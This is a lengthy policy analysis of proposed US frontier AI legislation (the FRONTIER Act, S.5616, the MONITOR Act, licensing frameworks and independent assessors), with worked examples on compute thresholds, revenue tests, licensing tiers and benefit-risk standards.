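The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S.5616) has the widest definition of the bills with confirmed figures. It would cover any model above 10^26 operations that people in the United States can use, if the model is general-purpose or designed for biology, chemistry, nuclear technology or hacking. It could apply to a university or a foreign laboratory as easily as to a large US company. The clause on specialised models would probably add few models, since they too would have to exceed 10^26 operations.

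The figures for Anthropic come from the policy framework it published in June 2026. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the company's later private draft as putting that framework into legal language, but gives the dollar amounts only for the framework. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes Trahan's November revision of the FRONTIER Act but mentions no change to the thresholds.

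### The tiers in the FRONTIER Act

The July text from the U.S. House applies to foundation models, which it defines as models trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A foundation model that took more than 10^26 operations to train is a frontier model. Any organisation that has trained or started to train a frontier model is a frontier developer, whatever its revenue.

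The two higher tiers are based on a company's revenue and AI development spending over the previous 36 months. A large frontier developer has both gross revenue above $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion. For a very large one, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion. A company's tier can change on the first day of any month. Each tier carries the duties of the tiers below it, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Those duties range from public reports on new models in the lowest tier to continuous outside assessment in the highest. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a July 2026 commentary from the Canary Institute, estimates that the top tier would contain about five companies.

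The bill adds together the money of a developer and its affiliates, so that a company can't escape a tier by moving its research into a separate firm. But it defines an affiliate as an entity that controls, or is controlled by, another "through an intermediary". Read literally, that could leave out a subsidiary that its parent owns directly. This looks like a drafting mistake that would be easy to correct.

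A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise any of the thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. The Under Secretary would have to consider whether to raise them at least every two years. Under the bill, the thresholds should cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and no others, accounting for progress in hardware and algorithms.

Cheaper hardware lets more firms train harmless models above 10^26 operations, which is a reason to raise the threshold. But firms with better algorithms can train dangerous models below it, which is a reason to lower it, and only Congress could do that. Letting the Under Secretary only raise the threshold does give companies some certainty, because no official could extend the law to a smaller developer by regulation. In its commentary, the Canary Institute calls for the reverse, a power only to lower the compute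 threshold. Allowing changes in both directions would fit the bill's own criteria better than either version.

### Counting to 10^26

Developers can estimate training compute with a simple formula:

compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters here are the model's weights, and tokens are word fragments. For each token, the model performs about two operations per active parameter to make its prediction, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. The formula counts only active parameters because many models use only some of their weights for any one token. A model with a trillion weights that uses 50 billion for each token counts as 50 billion.

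Consider two hypothetical models. The smaller has 50 billion active parameters, and its developer trains it on 30 trillion tokens:

6 × (5 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 operations

That is about 11 times below the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The larger has 400 billion active parameters and 50 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations

That is 20% above it.

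Later training counts towards the total, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the developer rewards success. A developer who stopped the main training at 9 × 10^25 operations and then used 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning would exceed the 10^26 threshold. The developer of the smaller hypothetical model could add a further ten times its original training and stay just below the threshold.

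If the smaller model were an efficient open-weight model, the July text would let its developer publish the weights without reporting on it, however well it performed at hacking or biology. This would be true even for a company in the top tier, because the safety plan the bill requires need only cover the company's frontier models.

The FRONTIER Act is less clear about fine-tuning by someone other than the original developer. Suppose a hospital downloads the larger model and trains it slightly further on medical notes. The act counts the computing used for the original training as well as for later changes that "the developer" makes to an earlier model. On one reading, the hospital has made a new frontier model and must report on it, though it used almost none of the computing itself. The more sensible reading counts only the computing the hospital used, but the text should make that explicit.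 S.5616 is clearer and stricter because it defines anyone who fine-tunes a covered model as a developer. That would discourage people from adapting the most capable open-weight models, even for harmless work.

The AI Kill Switch Act's cost test can initially produce a similar threshold, but a fixed cost test becomes more lenient as computing gets cheaper. Suppose a rented chip costs $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. An hour then yields 1.44 × 10^18 operations, and $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25. On those assumptions, the larger hypothetical model would cost about $167 million to train and the smaller about $12.5 million. If the rental price fell by half, $100 million would buy 1.4 × 10^26 operations, and the bill would no longer cover the larger model, even though its capabilities were the same.

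### Free models and revenue tests

The revenue tests differ in which revenue they count. The FRONTIER Act counts all of a company's gross revenue, so a technology company that earns its money from advertising could not avoid the higher tiers by giving its models away. Anthropic's June framework counts revenue from AI. The AI Kill Switch Act counts what an operator has earned from the specific system it offers to others, according to Broadband Breakfast.

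That last test works poorly for open-weight models because the income from a published model may be split among many companies. If ten hosting companies each earned $100 million a year from the same model, it would bring in $1 billion, but no company would reach $500 million. People running the model on their own machines would add nothing to the total. The test also uses income from the previous year, when a new model would have earned nothing. The shutdown power would therefore not cover a new model in its first months of use unless the law treated it as a continuation of an older product.

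Coverage also depends on whether a proposal requires both revenue and spending or only one of them. Suppose an investor-funded laboratory trains the larger hypothetical model and publishes it for free. It spends $1.2 billion a year on AI research and earns $20 million over three years. S.5616 would cover the model. Anthropic's June framework would cover the laboratory based on its spending alone, assuming the model counted as "very large". The FRONTIER Act would keep the laboratory in the lowest tier because its revenue is below $50 million, and the AI Kill Switch Act would not apply.

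The House sponsors' June discussion draft excluded any developer with revenue of $50 million or less, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains, whereas the state laws it drew on applied a revenue test only to large developers. The draft's main duties fell on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI among the companies the draft would cover. Utah's HB 286, which died in the state senate this year, combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with the same $500 million revenue figure, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

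The Canary Institute's commentary called the June version the "Ilya loophole", after Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence was worth $32 billion when the commentator last checked and had published almost nothing about its work. The July text removed the revenue test from the lowest tier, so such a company would have to file basic reports once it crossed the compute threshold. The loophole is only partly closed, because a company with no revenue would still never count as a large developer, however much it spent. Changing "and" to "or" in the definition of a large developer would fix that, but it would also bring in any frontier developer with more than $50 million in revenue over three years, so Congress would probably have to raise the revenue figure too.

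### What training compute leaves out

Training compute is a good proxy for danger only if models need a lot of it to become dangerous, and efficiency gains reduce how much they need. A developer who found a way to train the larger hypothetical model with 17% less compute would bring it under 10^26 operations without reducing its abilities. If better methods halved the required compute three times, the same abilities would take 1.5 × 10^25 operations, less than a sixth of the threshold.

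Distillation makes the count even less meaningful. Suppose the larger hypothetical model generates a trillion tokens of answers, and the smaller one's developer uses them as additional training data. Generating the answers takes about 8 × 10^23 operations, at two per active parameter per token. Training on them takes another 3 × 10^23. Even if the law counted both, the smaller model's total would rise only from 9 × 10^24 to about 10^25. The FRONTIER Act's definition does not mention the computing used to produce the larger model, although much of the smaller model's ability may come from that computing.

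A model can also do better if it uses more computing to answer. Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they reply, and a user can run many attempts and keep the best. If the smaller hypothetical model wrote 10 million tokens while working on one problem, it would use about 10^18 operations, a hundred-millionth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. None of this computing counts as training. With hosted access, the developer can cap how long a model works on a request, but people who have downloaded the weights can use as much computing as they can pay for.

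The main reply to these objections is that a regulator can check compute before a model is released. A developer has to reserve chips for weeks or months, so it knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts, and cloud bills and electricity use leave a record. S.5616, for example, defines a covered data centre as one that can in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. Such a centre would reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days at full speed, or about 29 days at a more realistic 40%. A company can also tell from its own plans that it is nowhere near the threshold, without hiring anyone to test its models, which spares most universities and small firms any work.

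That is a strong argument for using compute to decide which developers must report their plans and test their models, but it doesn't show that models below the threshold are safe. If the rules left out a dangerous open-weight model, nobody could undo its release.

### Capability as the trigger

A capability trigger would apply the law to any model that could do certain dangerous things, however its developer trained it. It would cover the smaller hypothetical model if that model could carry out a serious cyberattack, and exempt the larger one if it were harmless. In principle this is the better test, because lawmakers are worried about what a model can do.

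If a law covered only models above a capability threshold, a developer could not know whether its model was covered until it had trained and tested it. By then, its staff might already be using the model, or someone might have stolen it. Every developer, even one with no dangerous models, would also have to do some testing to find out whether the law applied.

The results depend on how hard the testers try. A developer that ran only the published version of gpt-oss would have learned much less than OpenAI did by training it to be dangerous. A company has little reason to make that effort if a low score lets it avoid regulation. Biology is even harder to turn into a legal test. If the law had applied to models that "substantially help" a novice make a virus, a developer and the government could each have cited the inconclusive 2025 laboratory trial in court to support its side.

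Under the FRONTIER Act, capability matters at a later stage, when a large developer would have to set its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assess each frontier model against them. What counts as dangerous depends partly on the bill's definition of catastrophic risk, which excludes information that people can already get in a similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer therefore could not excuse its model's output just by showing that a rival's model gave the same information. But another clause limits the weapons risk to assistance that is "not publicly available", and a developer might argue that a free open-weight model makes such help public. The bill should specify which comparison applies, because the choice affects how much risk a model is judged to add to what already exists, known as its marginal risk.

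Under S.5616, the Commerce Secretary would send Congress recommended changes to the definition at least every two years, based on models' ability to pose chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. The House sponsors' June draft had a similar process, with annual recommendations on key definitions from 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Updates would be slow, however, since Congress would have to pass a new law each time.

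A better design would keep 10^26 operations as the automatic trigger and let the regulator add a particular model below it when tests show a dangerous ability. This could work for hosted models even after release, but open-weight models would have to be tested before publication, so the rules would need a lower threshold for requiring developers to run the tests. A threshold of 10^25 operations would still be too high to cover the smaller hypothetical model, but 5 × 10^24 would cover it. The lower Congress set the threshold, the more small developers would have to test harmless models before publishing them.

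## Licences that decide who may receive a model

A company can normally publish software whenever it likes, and the government needs a legal reason to stop it. Under a licensing law, releasing a model is illegal until an official approves it. To get approval, the developer must apply and submit evidence that the model is safe enough.

Approval can also come with limits on who receives the product. The US Food and Drug Administration allows shops to sell some medicines to anyone and restricts others to people with a prescription. A licence for an AI model could likewise allow a developer to publish the weights, to offer hosted access to the public, or to serve only customers it has checked.

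### The framework with tiers, and its forerunners

In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran (Republicans), Jack Reed (Democrat) and Angus King (independent) proposed a system of this kind. Their framework dealt only with biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats, and applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer would have had to notify a federal oversight body before training such a model and get a licence before releasing it. Licences would have been tiered, so that a low-risk model could qualify for open release, while a riskier one might be limited to vetted customers or to restricted public use.

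The tiers make a refusal less drastic. A developer that is refused permission to publish its weights can still run the model on its own servers for hospitals and software companies, so the public loses only some of the model's benefits.

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a licensing framework seven months earlier, in September 2023. They proposed an independent oversight body that would license companies developing advanced general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or systems for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To keep a licence, a company would have to manage risks, test before release and report harmful incidents. The framework focused mainly on company conduct and had no tiers for how widely a company could share a model. By 2025 the two senators had moved to a bill that would require government testing before release, which Biometric Update describes in *bill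 before congress would push federal oversight into frontier ai*.

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published a more detailed model bill in April 2024. It would have created a new agency, sorted AI systems into levels of concern, and required permits for the most worrying ones. Developers of narrow tools, such as software for self-driving cars, could have used a short form to get a quick exemption. The form addressed a problem for any licensing office, how to avoid spending its time on harmless products. No member of Congress introduced the bill.

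### S.5616 from notice to appeal

In December 2024 the four senators, joined by the Democrat Maggie Hassan, turned their framework into a bill, S.5616, that was weaker in two ways. It dropped the tiers, and it replaced the requirement for government approval before release with a requirement that developers notify the government, which could prohibit release.

The bill would create an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department within 180 days of enactment. The president would appoint an under secretary with national security experience to run it, subject to Senate confirmation. Eight other agencies, including the National Security Agency and the Department of Energy, would each lend at least one employee for a year or more. The office could also hire up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules on appointment and pay. The bill authorises $50 million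 in total.

In the first year, the office would write the test that developers must use and a standard guide for scoring the results. The test could cover only chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. It would measure how far a model raises those risks above a baseline, which the bill defines as what a person could do without access to any covered frontier model.

That baseline partly solves the problem of small increases adding up, which Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI raised. It leaves out every model above 10^26 operations, so a developer could not defend a dangerous model by pointing to a rival's equally dangerous one. But it includes models below that threshold, so if someone published an efficient open-weight model that was good at hacking, the baseline would rise and larger models would look less dangerous by comparison.

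A developer that wanted to release a covered model would then go through these steps:

1. It runs the official test itself.
2. It sends the results and a written notice to the under secretary.
3. The under secretary may open a review, and can demand further material. The bill does not require a review of every model.
4. The office scores the results, decides whether the developer has done enough to reduce the risks, and checks that it has followed the rest of the law.
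5. The office finishes within 90 days of accepting the notice, and tells the developer the result within five more days.

The under secretary could prohibit release only on the ground that the model poses "insufficiently mitigated" risks of the listed kinds to national security, and would have to explain any refusal. The developer could then submit new material for a second review, which would take up to 90 days, or appeal to the Commerce Secretary, who would also have 90 days. A developer that failed both reviews and then lost its appeal could spend about nine months in the process. The process might take longer, because the 90 days run from when the office accepts the notice, and the bill sets no deadline for accepting it.

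The bill's most serious weakness is that it doesn't require developers to wait for a decision before releasing a model. It bans the release of a model that the under secretary has prohibited, but a model under review is not yet prohibited, so a developer could publish the weights the day after sending its notice. A prohibition three months later would then have almost no effect, whereas a developer that only hosted the model could still switch it off. The Commerce Secretary could set timelines by regulation and might use that power to impose a waiting period, but a developer could argue in court that Congress had chosen not to require one. Congress could prevent that dispute by adding a sentence to the bill that requires developers to wait.

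The penalties make this gap worse. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years. A developer that published without giving notice would instead face a fine of up to $1 million a day under a different provision. At the maximum rate, the fine would take over five months to reach $167 million, the approximate training cost of the larger hypothetical model in the discussion of thresholds. A rich developer that expected a refusal would therefore risk less by publishing before the government had decided. The attorney general could ask a court to intervene, but would have to do so before the weights were out.

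Without the tiers, it is also unclear whether approval for one form of release covers others. The bill defines deployment as giving anyone outside the developer's custody access to a model, and expressly includes open-source release. A developer might pass review with a plan for hosted access, then publish the weights a year later. Publication is also deployment, so the natural reading is that the developer must test and notify again. But the bill provides for prohibiting a model, not a form of release, so a developer might argue that the first review permanently cleared the model. If Congress revives the bill, the text should require a new review for each wider form of release.

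S.5616 also covers companies that supply computing power. Cloud providers and sellers of advanced chips would have to check their foreign customers, recording each customer's name, internet address (if any), true owners, and where it will use the product. They would also have to report customers who might threaten national security. Owners of the largest data centres would have to tell the office where those centres are. These duties would help the office notice a large unreported training run, but they would work less well for a run inside the United States, because the customer checks apply only to foreign customers.

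### The MONITOR Act

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would restore the rule that S.5616 dropped. Hashim and colleagues call the bill "a full-on licensing regime", in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organizations, which are private bodies licensed to assess developers, would evaluate models for a new regulator in the Commerce Department. Stronger state laws would stay in force. Schiff's office said in a release carried by Targeted News Service that the bill was aimed at "the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development".

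A private body would therefore judge the evidence about the model, and the government would decide whether the developer may release it. Officials who answer to the public would keep the legal decision without having to build every test themselves. However, the licence would be only as reliable as the private assessment, because a regulator with few testers of its own would find it hard to overrule a favourable report.

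The difference between S.5616 and a licensing rule like Schiff's is clearest when the regulator is slow. If a developer applies on 1 March and the government has not decided by 1 July, the developer would still be waiting under the licensing rule but could have released the model in March under S.5616 as written. The licence is clearly safer for published weights, since the government cannot recall them if it later refuses the application. Its advantage is less clear for hosted access, because the government could allow the release and order the developer to withdraw the model if the review went badly.

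How strict the MONITOR Act is in practice will depend largely on how long the regulator has to decide, what grounds it may refuse on, and whether it can approve hosted access while refusing publication. If it can't separate the two, it would have to approve or refuse each model outright, and would either keep useful systems from everyone or allow dangerous weights to be published.

Schiff bases his case for a binding law on competition between companies. In October he said voluntary commitments could not hold because there was "too much of a collective action problem" across the industry, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. A company that delays a model for safety reasons loses customers to one that doesn't, so each has a reason to hurry even if all would prefer to slow down. A licence removes that disadvantage by making every covered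 company wait. Schiff had already called for independent monitors inside AI companies in September. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, argued that a law should make these monitors compulsory for every company.

The argument is persuasive for US companies but much weaker for the world as a whole. A developer in China can publish its weights from a Chinese server without an American licence. S.5616 was written to cover such developers by applying to any model that people in the United States can use, but a fine is hard to collect from a company with no US business.

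### Chartering the company

Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act would license AI companies as well as their riskier products. A company worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast. A new National AI Charter Authority, funded by charter fees, would approve smaller companies. Every charter would come up for renewal after ten years. Before releasing a high-risk system, a company would have to prove it safe in an isolated government testing facility and get federal approval.

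The plan is based on banking regulation, under which a firm needs a charter to open and then accepts continuing supervision. Executives of AI companies would sign safety certifications every quarter under penalty of perjury. Company boards would include a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate. A company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems but not both, which would force large changes on firms that own data centres and also build models. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, endorsed the plan and pointed out that banks, drug makers and nuclear operators already accept similar public conditions.

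A charter gives the government leverage over conduct that a product licence does not cover, such as poor security or false reports to regulators, because the whole business is at stake. But it is a clumsy way to control proliferation. Congress would have to vote on each large company, and it has struggled to pass even one AI safety law. Refusing to renew a charter after ten years would have no effect on weights the company had already published. Control over who receives a model would come from the separate approval for high-risk systems, but the framework would need to define those systems much more precisely before anyone could apply that requirement. It would also need to specify whether a university or a group of volunteers that publishes weights counts as an "AI company".

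### One model through a tiered licence

Suppose Congress had enacted the April 2024 tiers together with S.5616's 90-day deadline and a ban on release in the meantime. The developer of the larger hypothetical model, which is just above the 10^26 threshold, wants to publish the weights and sell hosted access. Several computer security firms have also asked to use the model without the filters that block hacking requests.

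The developer has to test three versions of the model, because each form of release gives people a different version. The public would use the hosted model with its safeguards on, and the security firms would use it with the filters off. People who downloaded the weights could retrain the model, so the developer's staff must first retrain a copy to be as dangerous as they can make it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. In this invented case, none of the versions helps much with biological weapons, and they differ only in how much they help with hacking.

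| Form of release | Version tested | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | Copy retrained to be dangerous | Completes an attack on a simulated company network | Refused for now |
| Hosted access for the public | Model with all safeguards | Blocks nearly all requests for help with an attack | Approved, with a duty to report misuse |
| Hosted access for security firms | Model without hacking filters | Completes the attack, and finds many flaws that owners can repair | Approved for named customers |

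On day 90 the office issues a licence for the two hosted forms. The security firms may not share their accounts, and the developer must keep records of how they use the model. Ordinary customers notice little. However, a hospital that cannot send patient records to an outside server does not benefit, because it needed the weights. For such cases, the office could add a fourth form of release that gives a named institution a copy of the weights under strict security rules, but every extra copy increases the risk of theft.

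Eight months later the developer applies again to publish. Companies have repaired most of the flaws that the model could exploit, and the retrained copy now stalls early in an updated simulation, so the office approves. If the results had been worse, it could have kept the narrower licence. The main advantage of tiers is that the office can start with a limited release and widen it later.

The case is harder if a foreign laboratory publishes an equally capable model in the fourth month. Refusing the American developer a licence would then protect very little, and would deny the hospital a model it might trust more. But if the office approves every model once something similar is freely available, the least careful developer in the world sets the standard for everyone. Under S.5616's baseline, the office would ignore the foreign model if it took more than 10^26 operations to train and count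 it if it took fewer, which makes little sense as policy. Under a better rule, the office could consider what is already available but would refuse any model that would add noticeably to the danger.

### Delay, expertise, capture and political pressure

According to Biometric Update, the White House warns that heavy regulation could slow innovation and weaken the United States against China. A licence would most obviously do that by making developers wait for approval. AISI found that the best open-weight model was only about four months behind the leading closed models on short hacking tasks. If the next closed model spent ninety days of that gap in review, defenders waiting for it would have only about one month to repair their systems before criminals could download a similar open-weight model.

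Supporters can reply that developers already spend time testing, and that much of the review could happen during that work. Tiered access would do more to reduce delays. The office could let security firms and maintainers of important software use a model on the first day of the review, when the benefit is greatest and the number of users is small. If the office missed its deadline, the law could automatically allow hosted access while still requiring a decision before publication. A short-staffed office would then not hold up the whole industry, and it would keep control over publication, the only step that cannot be reversed.

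An office also needs people who can tell whether a model is dangerous. Such people are scarce, and AI companies pay them far more than the government does. Nat Purser, a policy director at a research institute that supports compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that models become harder to oversee and understand as they grow more powerful. Ten exercises like OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous, at an assumed $5 million each, would use up the $50 million that S.5616 provides.

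The bills would reduce the number of experts the government needs by having either the developer (S.5616) or a private verifier (the MONITOR Act) do the testing. The government would still need enough experts to recognise a weak test. S.5616 sensibly provides special hiring authority and staff on loan from the security agencies, but 50 special hires is few if the office must also write standards and supervise chip sales. Congress could cheaply strengthen oversight by requiring the office to repeat a sample of the tests itself.

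Critics of licensing also suspect that the largest companies want it in order to keep out competitors, and OpenAI's support for licences in 2023 strengthened that suspicion. The cost of applying is probably not the main barrier for rival developers of frontier models, since a $5 million application would add 3% to the $167 million needed to train the larger hypothetical model. But the cost could overwhelm people who adapt existing models, because S.5616 treats them as developers too. A hospital that spent $50,000 on fine-tuning and wanted to share the result might face an application costing a hundred times as much. The sponsors included a statement that new rules should not shut out new entrants, but the statement creates no exemption. A short form for minor changes, like the one in the Center for AI Policy's bill, would be more useful.

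Tiers also give large firms a less obvious advantage. Hosted access is safer than publication, so a regulator will approve it more readily, and the companies that make their money from it are mostly the biggest ones. A developer that gives its weights away could lose its whole strategy if the regulator refused to allow publication, while a rival that only hosts its models would be unaffected. Drafting can't entirely remove this advantage, because it comes from a real difference in risk. Congress can limit the damage by requiring the regulator to show, for each refusal, what extra danger publication would bring.

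The last objection is that a president could use approvals to reward friends and punish critics, and recent experience strengthens it. In August 2026 five Democratic senators, including Schiff, complained that the administration treated new models from Anthropic and OpenAI unpredictably and used opaque standards to judge national security risk (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). They also raised basic questions about Executive Order 14409, under which the White House reviews models before release if their developers agree.

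Four months later Schiff proposed giving the government a stronger power over the same companies. The two positions are consistent if a written law would restrain officials better than the present arrangement does. On that view, licensing adds little to the power of an administration that can already suspend models case by case. It also leaves less room for favouritism, because officials would have to follow stated criteria, meet deadlines and give reasons that a court could examine.

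How easily a president could misuse a licensing law depends on its drafting, and S.5616 leaves room for misuse. "Insufficiently mitigated" risk to national security is a broad ground, and judges tend to defer to the government when it cites national security. Appeals go from one presidential appointee to another in the same department. The bill also lets the under secretary choose which models to review, so a president who wanted to hurt a company could have its application reviewed at length while a favoured rival's notice went through without review. Requiring review of every covered model would remove that choice. Publishing the reasons for each decision, without dangerous technical details, would let outsiders compare how the office treated different companies. Appeals to a panel whose members serve fixed terms would also help, though a president might still fill its vacancies with allies.

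## Testing before release, with power to block

Unlike a licence, which requires approval before release, a power to block lets the developer release a model unless the government finds grounds to stop it. S.5616 works this way as written, since it prohibits release only after the under secretary has objected. Laws of this kind depend more on testing than licences do, because an office with only a power to block needs evidence before it can act, while a licensing office that knows too little about a model can withhold approval.

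### The voluntary system

At the start of June 2026 the White House issued Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, the White House reviews a model before release if the developer agrees. OpenAI published its blueprint for federal rules the next day, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026).

In practice a developer may find it hard to refuse. The government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models the same month. In August ARI (2026), an advocacy group that wants a federal safety law, wrote that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". ARI has an interest in making the present system look arbitrary, but five Democratic senators made a similar complaint that month.

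On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The White House's SI Force later set 31 December as the deadline for hiring the auditors, so their first findings are unlikely before 2027. In *United States*, a legal overview from November, Tam counts the accord among the administration's voluntary, industry-led safeguards. No court could enforce it against a company that missed the deadline.

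Voluntary review can start quickly and change as models change, which a statute can't easily do. But while the criteria stay unpublished, a developer can't predict which test results would lead the government to object, and outsiders can't tell whether a model was released because it did well in testing or because its developer had connections in the White House. The proposals in Congress would put the criteria in writing, though they differ on who would apply them. In the table, "not confirmed" means a proposal may well settle the point.

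| Design | Who tests or assesses | When | Standard | Who can block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, June 2026 | Government reviewers | Before release, if the developer agrees | Unpublished as of August | The White House, in practice |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Auditors whom the company hires | After hiring, due by 31 December | Not confirmed | Nobody, under the accord itself |
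| FRONTIER Act, July text | The developer, plus licensed private assessors for the largest companies | Assessment reports at least every six months | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Commerce Secretary, if a catastrophic risk is imminent |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Before release, and during internal use | Binding federal standards | Commerce Department |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley and Blumenthal) | Energy Department | Before release | Criteria of the testing programme | Energy Department |
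| AI Safety Board bill | The board | During 45 days of access | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The developer, plus outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Regular reviews | Near-term risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |

### Reports, plans and audits in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would not require any government test before release. The July text from the U.S. House would require every frontier developer to publish a transparency report on each new or substantially changed model. The report would cover the model's intended uses and restrictions, any assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and how far outsiders took part. The developer could publish the report with the model, which would give officials no time to read it first.

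Developers in the lowest tier might have little to put in the report. The report must include the risk assessments a developer carried out under its safety framework, but only large developers need a framework. A start-up could train a frontier model, assess none of its risks, and truthfully report no assessments. Congress could fix this by requiring at least one assessment from every frontier developer.

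A large developer's framework is its published plan for finding, measuring and reducing catastrophic risk. It would have to explain how the company decides whether to release a model or use it internally. The new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for these plans within 180 days of enactment. A developer that broke its own plan would face a penalty of up to $1 million a day, so a promise in the plan to withhold any model that could attack a company network, for example, would become legally binding.

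However, the developer could change the promise. After a major change to its plan, it would have 30 days to publish its reasons. It could drop the promise, release the model the next day and explain the decision weeks later, provided the new plan still met the minimum requirements. Congress could prevent this by making major changes take effect 30 days after the developer publishes them.

An outside auditor would check once a year whether a large developer had followed its plan. The auditor would see unredacted records, and the developer would publish a redacted version of the findings within 30 days of receiving them. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the result. But a developer that fully followed a weak plan would pass the audit.

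### Private assessors with a government licence

Only very large developers would have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), licensed by the Under Secretary, to judge whether the plan itself was good enough. To get a licence, an IVO would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and describe its tests, its staff's qualifications and how it would keep its methods up to date.

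An IVO would have access to the developer's staff, systems and unredacted records. It would send each report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes before the government saw it. The report would have to describe any important restrictions the developer had placed on the IVO's access.

An IVO would assess a company's whole safety system, and the bill does not tie its reports to the release of particular models. A company could release a new model a month after one report and five months before the next. Two provisions would reduce this problem. If the IVO concluded that a model's new abilities had made an earlier favourable finding invalid, it would have to report that within seven days. The Under Secretary could also demand an extra assessment at any time, for example after a major change to a model. Neither provision would make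 the company wait for the result before releasing a model.

The assessments would also start late. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the Under Secretary would have until 28 August to write the licensing rules. If the first IVO able to take a client got its licence three months later, the largest companies would have until late November 2028 to hire one. The first six-monthly report might not arrive until May 2029, more than two years after enactment.

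Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed and promotes the IVO model, praises the bill for licensing competing assessors without writing one testing method into law. That is an advantage when models change every few months. But two IVOs could reach different conclusions about the same safeguards, and a developer would have a reason to hire the more lenient one. The bill allows the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for assessments, and these would therefore need to be demanding.

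### When benefits outweigh catastrophic risk

IVOs would judge whether a developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Under the July text, this means reducing risk enough that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. An economist would put the test like this:

expected benefits > probability of a catastrophe × loss if it happens

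Suppose a model would bring its users $20 billion in benefits a year and has a 1% annual chance of contributing to a $500 billion disaster. The expected loss is $5 billion a year, so the model passes. It would still pass at a 3% chance, with an expected loss of $15 billion. A less popular model with the same 1% chance of disaster but only $4 billion in benefits would fail.

Some weighing of benefits against risks is hard to avoid, because a law that allowed no catastrophic risk would prohibit almost every powerful model, including those that help hospitals and computer security firms. But this form of weighing lets developers of more useful models impose more danger on people who never use them.

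The standard also doesn't require every worthwhile safeguard. In the first example, suppose a filter costing $50 million a year would cut the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.1%. The filter would reduce the expected loss by $4.5 billion, but the model would still pass without it. A better standard would also require any safeguard that prevents more expected harm than it costs. Judges have long used a similar comparison in negligence cases.

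The larger difficulty is that nobody knows the probabilities. Tests can show that a model completes a simulated attack, but not how likely a criminal is to use it for a real one. If one assessor put the annual chance of the $500 billion disaster at 0.1% and another put it at 10%, the expected annual losses would be $0.5 billion and $50 billion. The first model would pass easily under the lower estimate and fail badly under the higher one. The bill also gives no method for comparing deaths with economic gains. The IVO's decisions would therefore depend more on its judgement than on its measurements.

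### From a bad assessment to a blocked model

A developer that received a bad report would have 14 days to describe how it was responding. The IVO would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether the response was adequate. By day 30 the developer would have to send the Under Secretary the main findings and that opinion.

The July text has no direct penalty for a developer that rejects the advice. Its section on IVOs sets fines for failures such as not hiring an IVO, denying it access, missing a report or misleading the government. The bill doesn't separately require a company to meet the benefits standard. The Under Secretary might partly close this gap through the minimum requirements for safety plans, but a developer could argue in court that Congress didn't intend that.

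Under the bill, the Commerce Secretary could block a model only by emergency order, and only for a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. An IVO that found such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. If the IVO instead concluded that a model's risks outweighed its benefits but that no disaster was impending, the developer could still release the model on schedule. Fathom wants the sponsors to add ways to make companies fix weaknesses before an emergency order would apply. The obvious one would be an order delaying release until the IVO accepts the developer's corrections.

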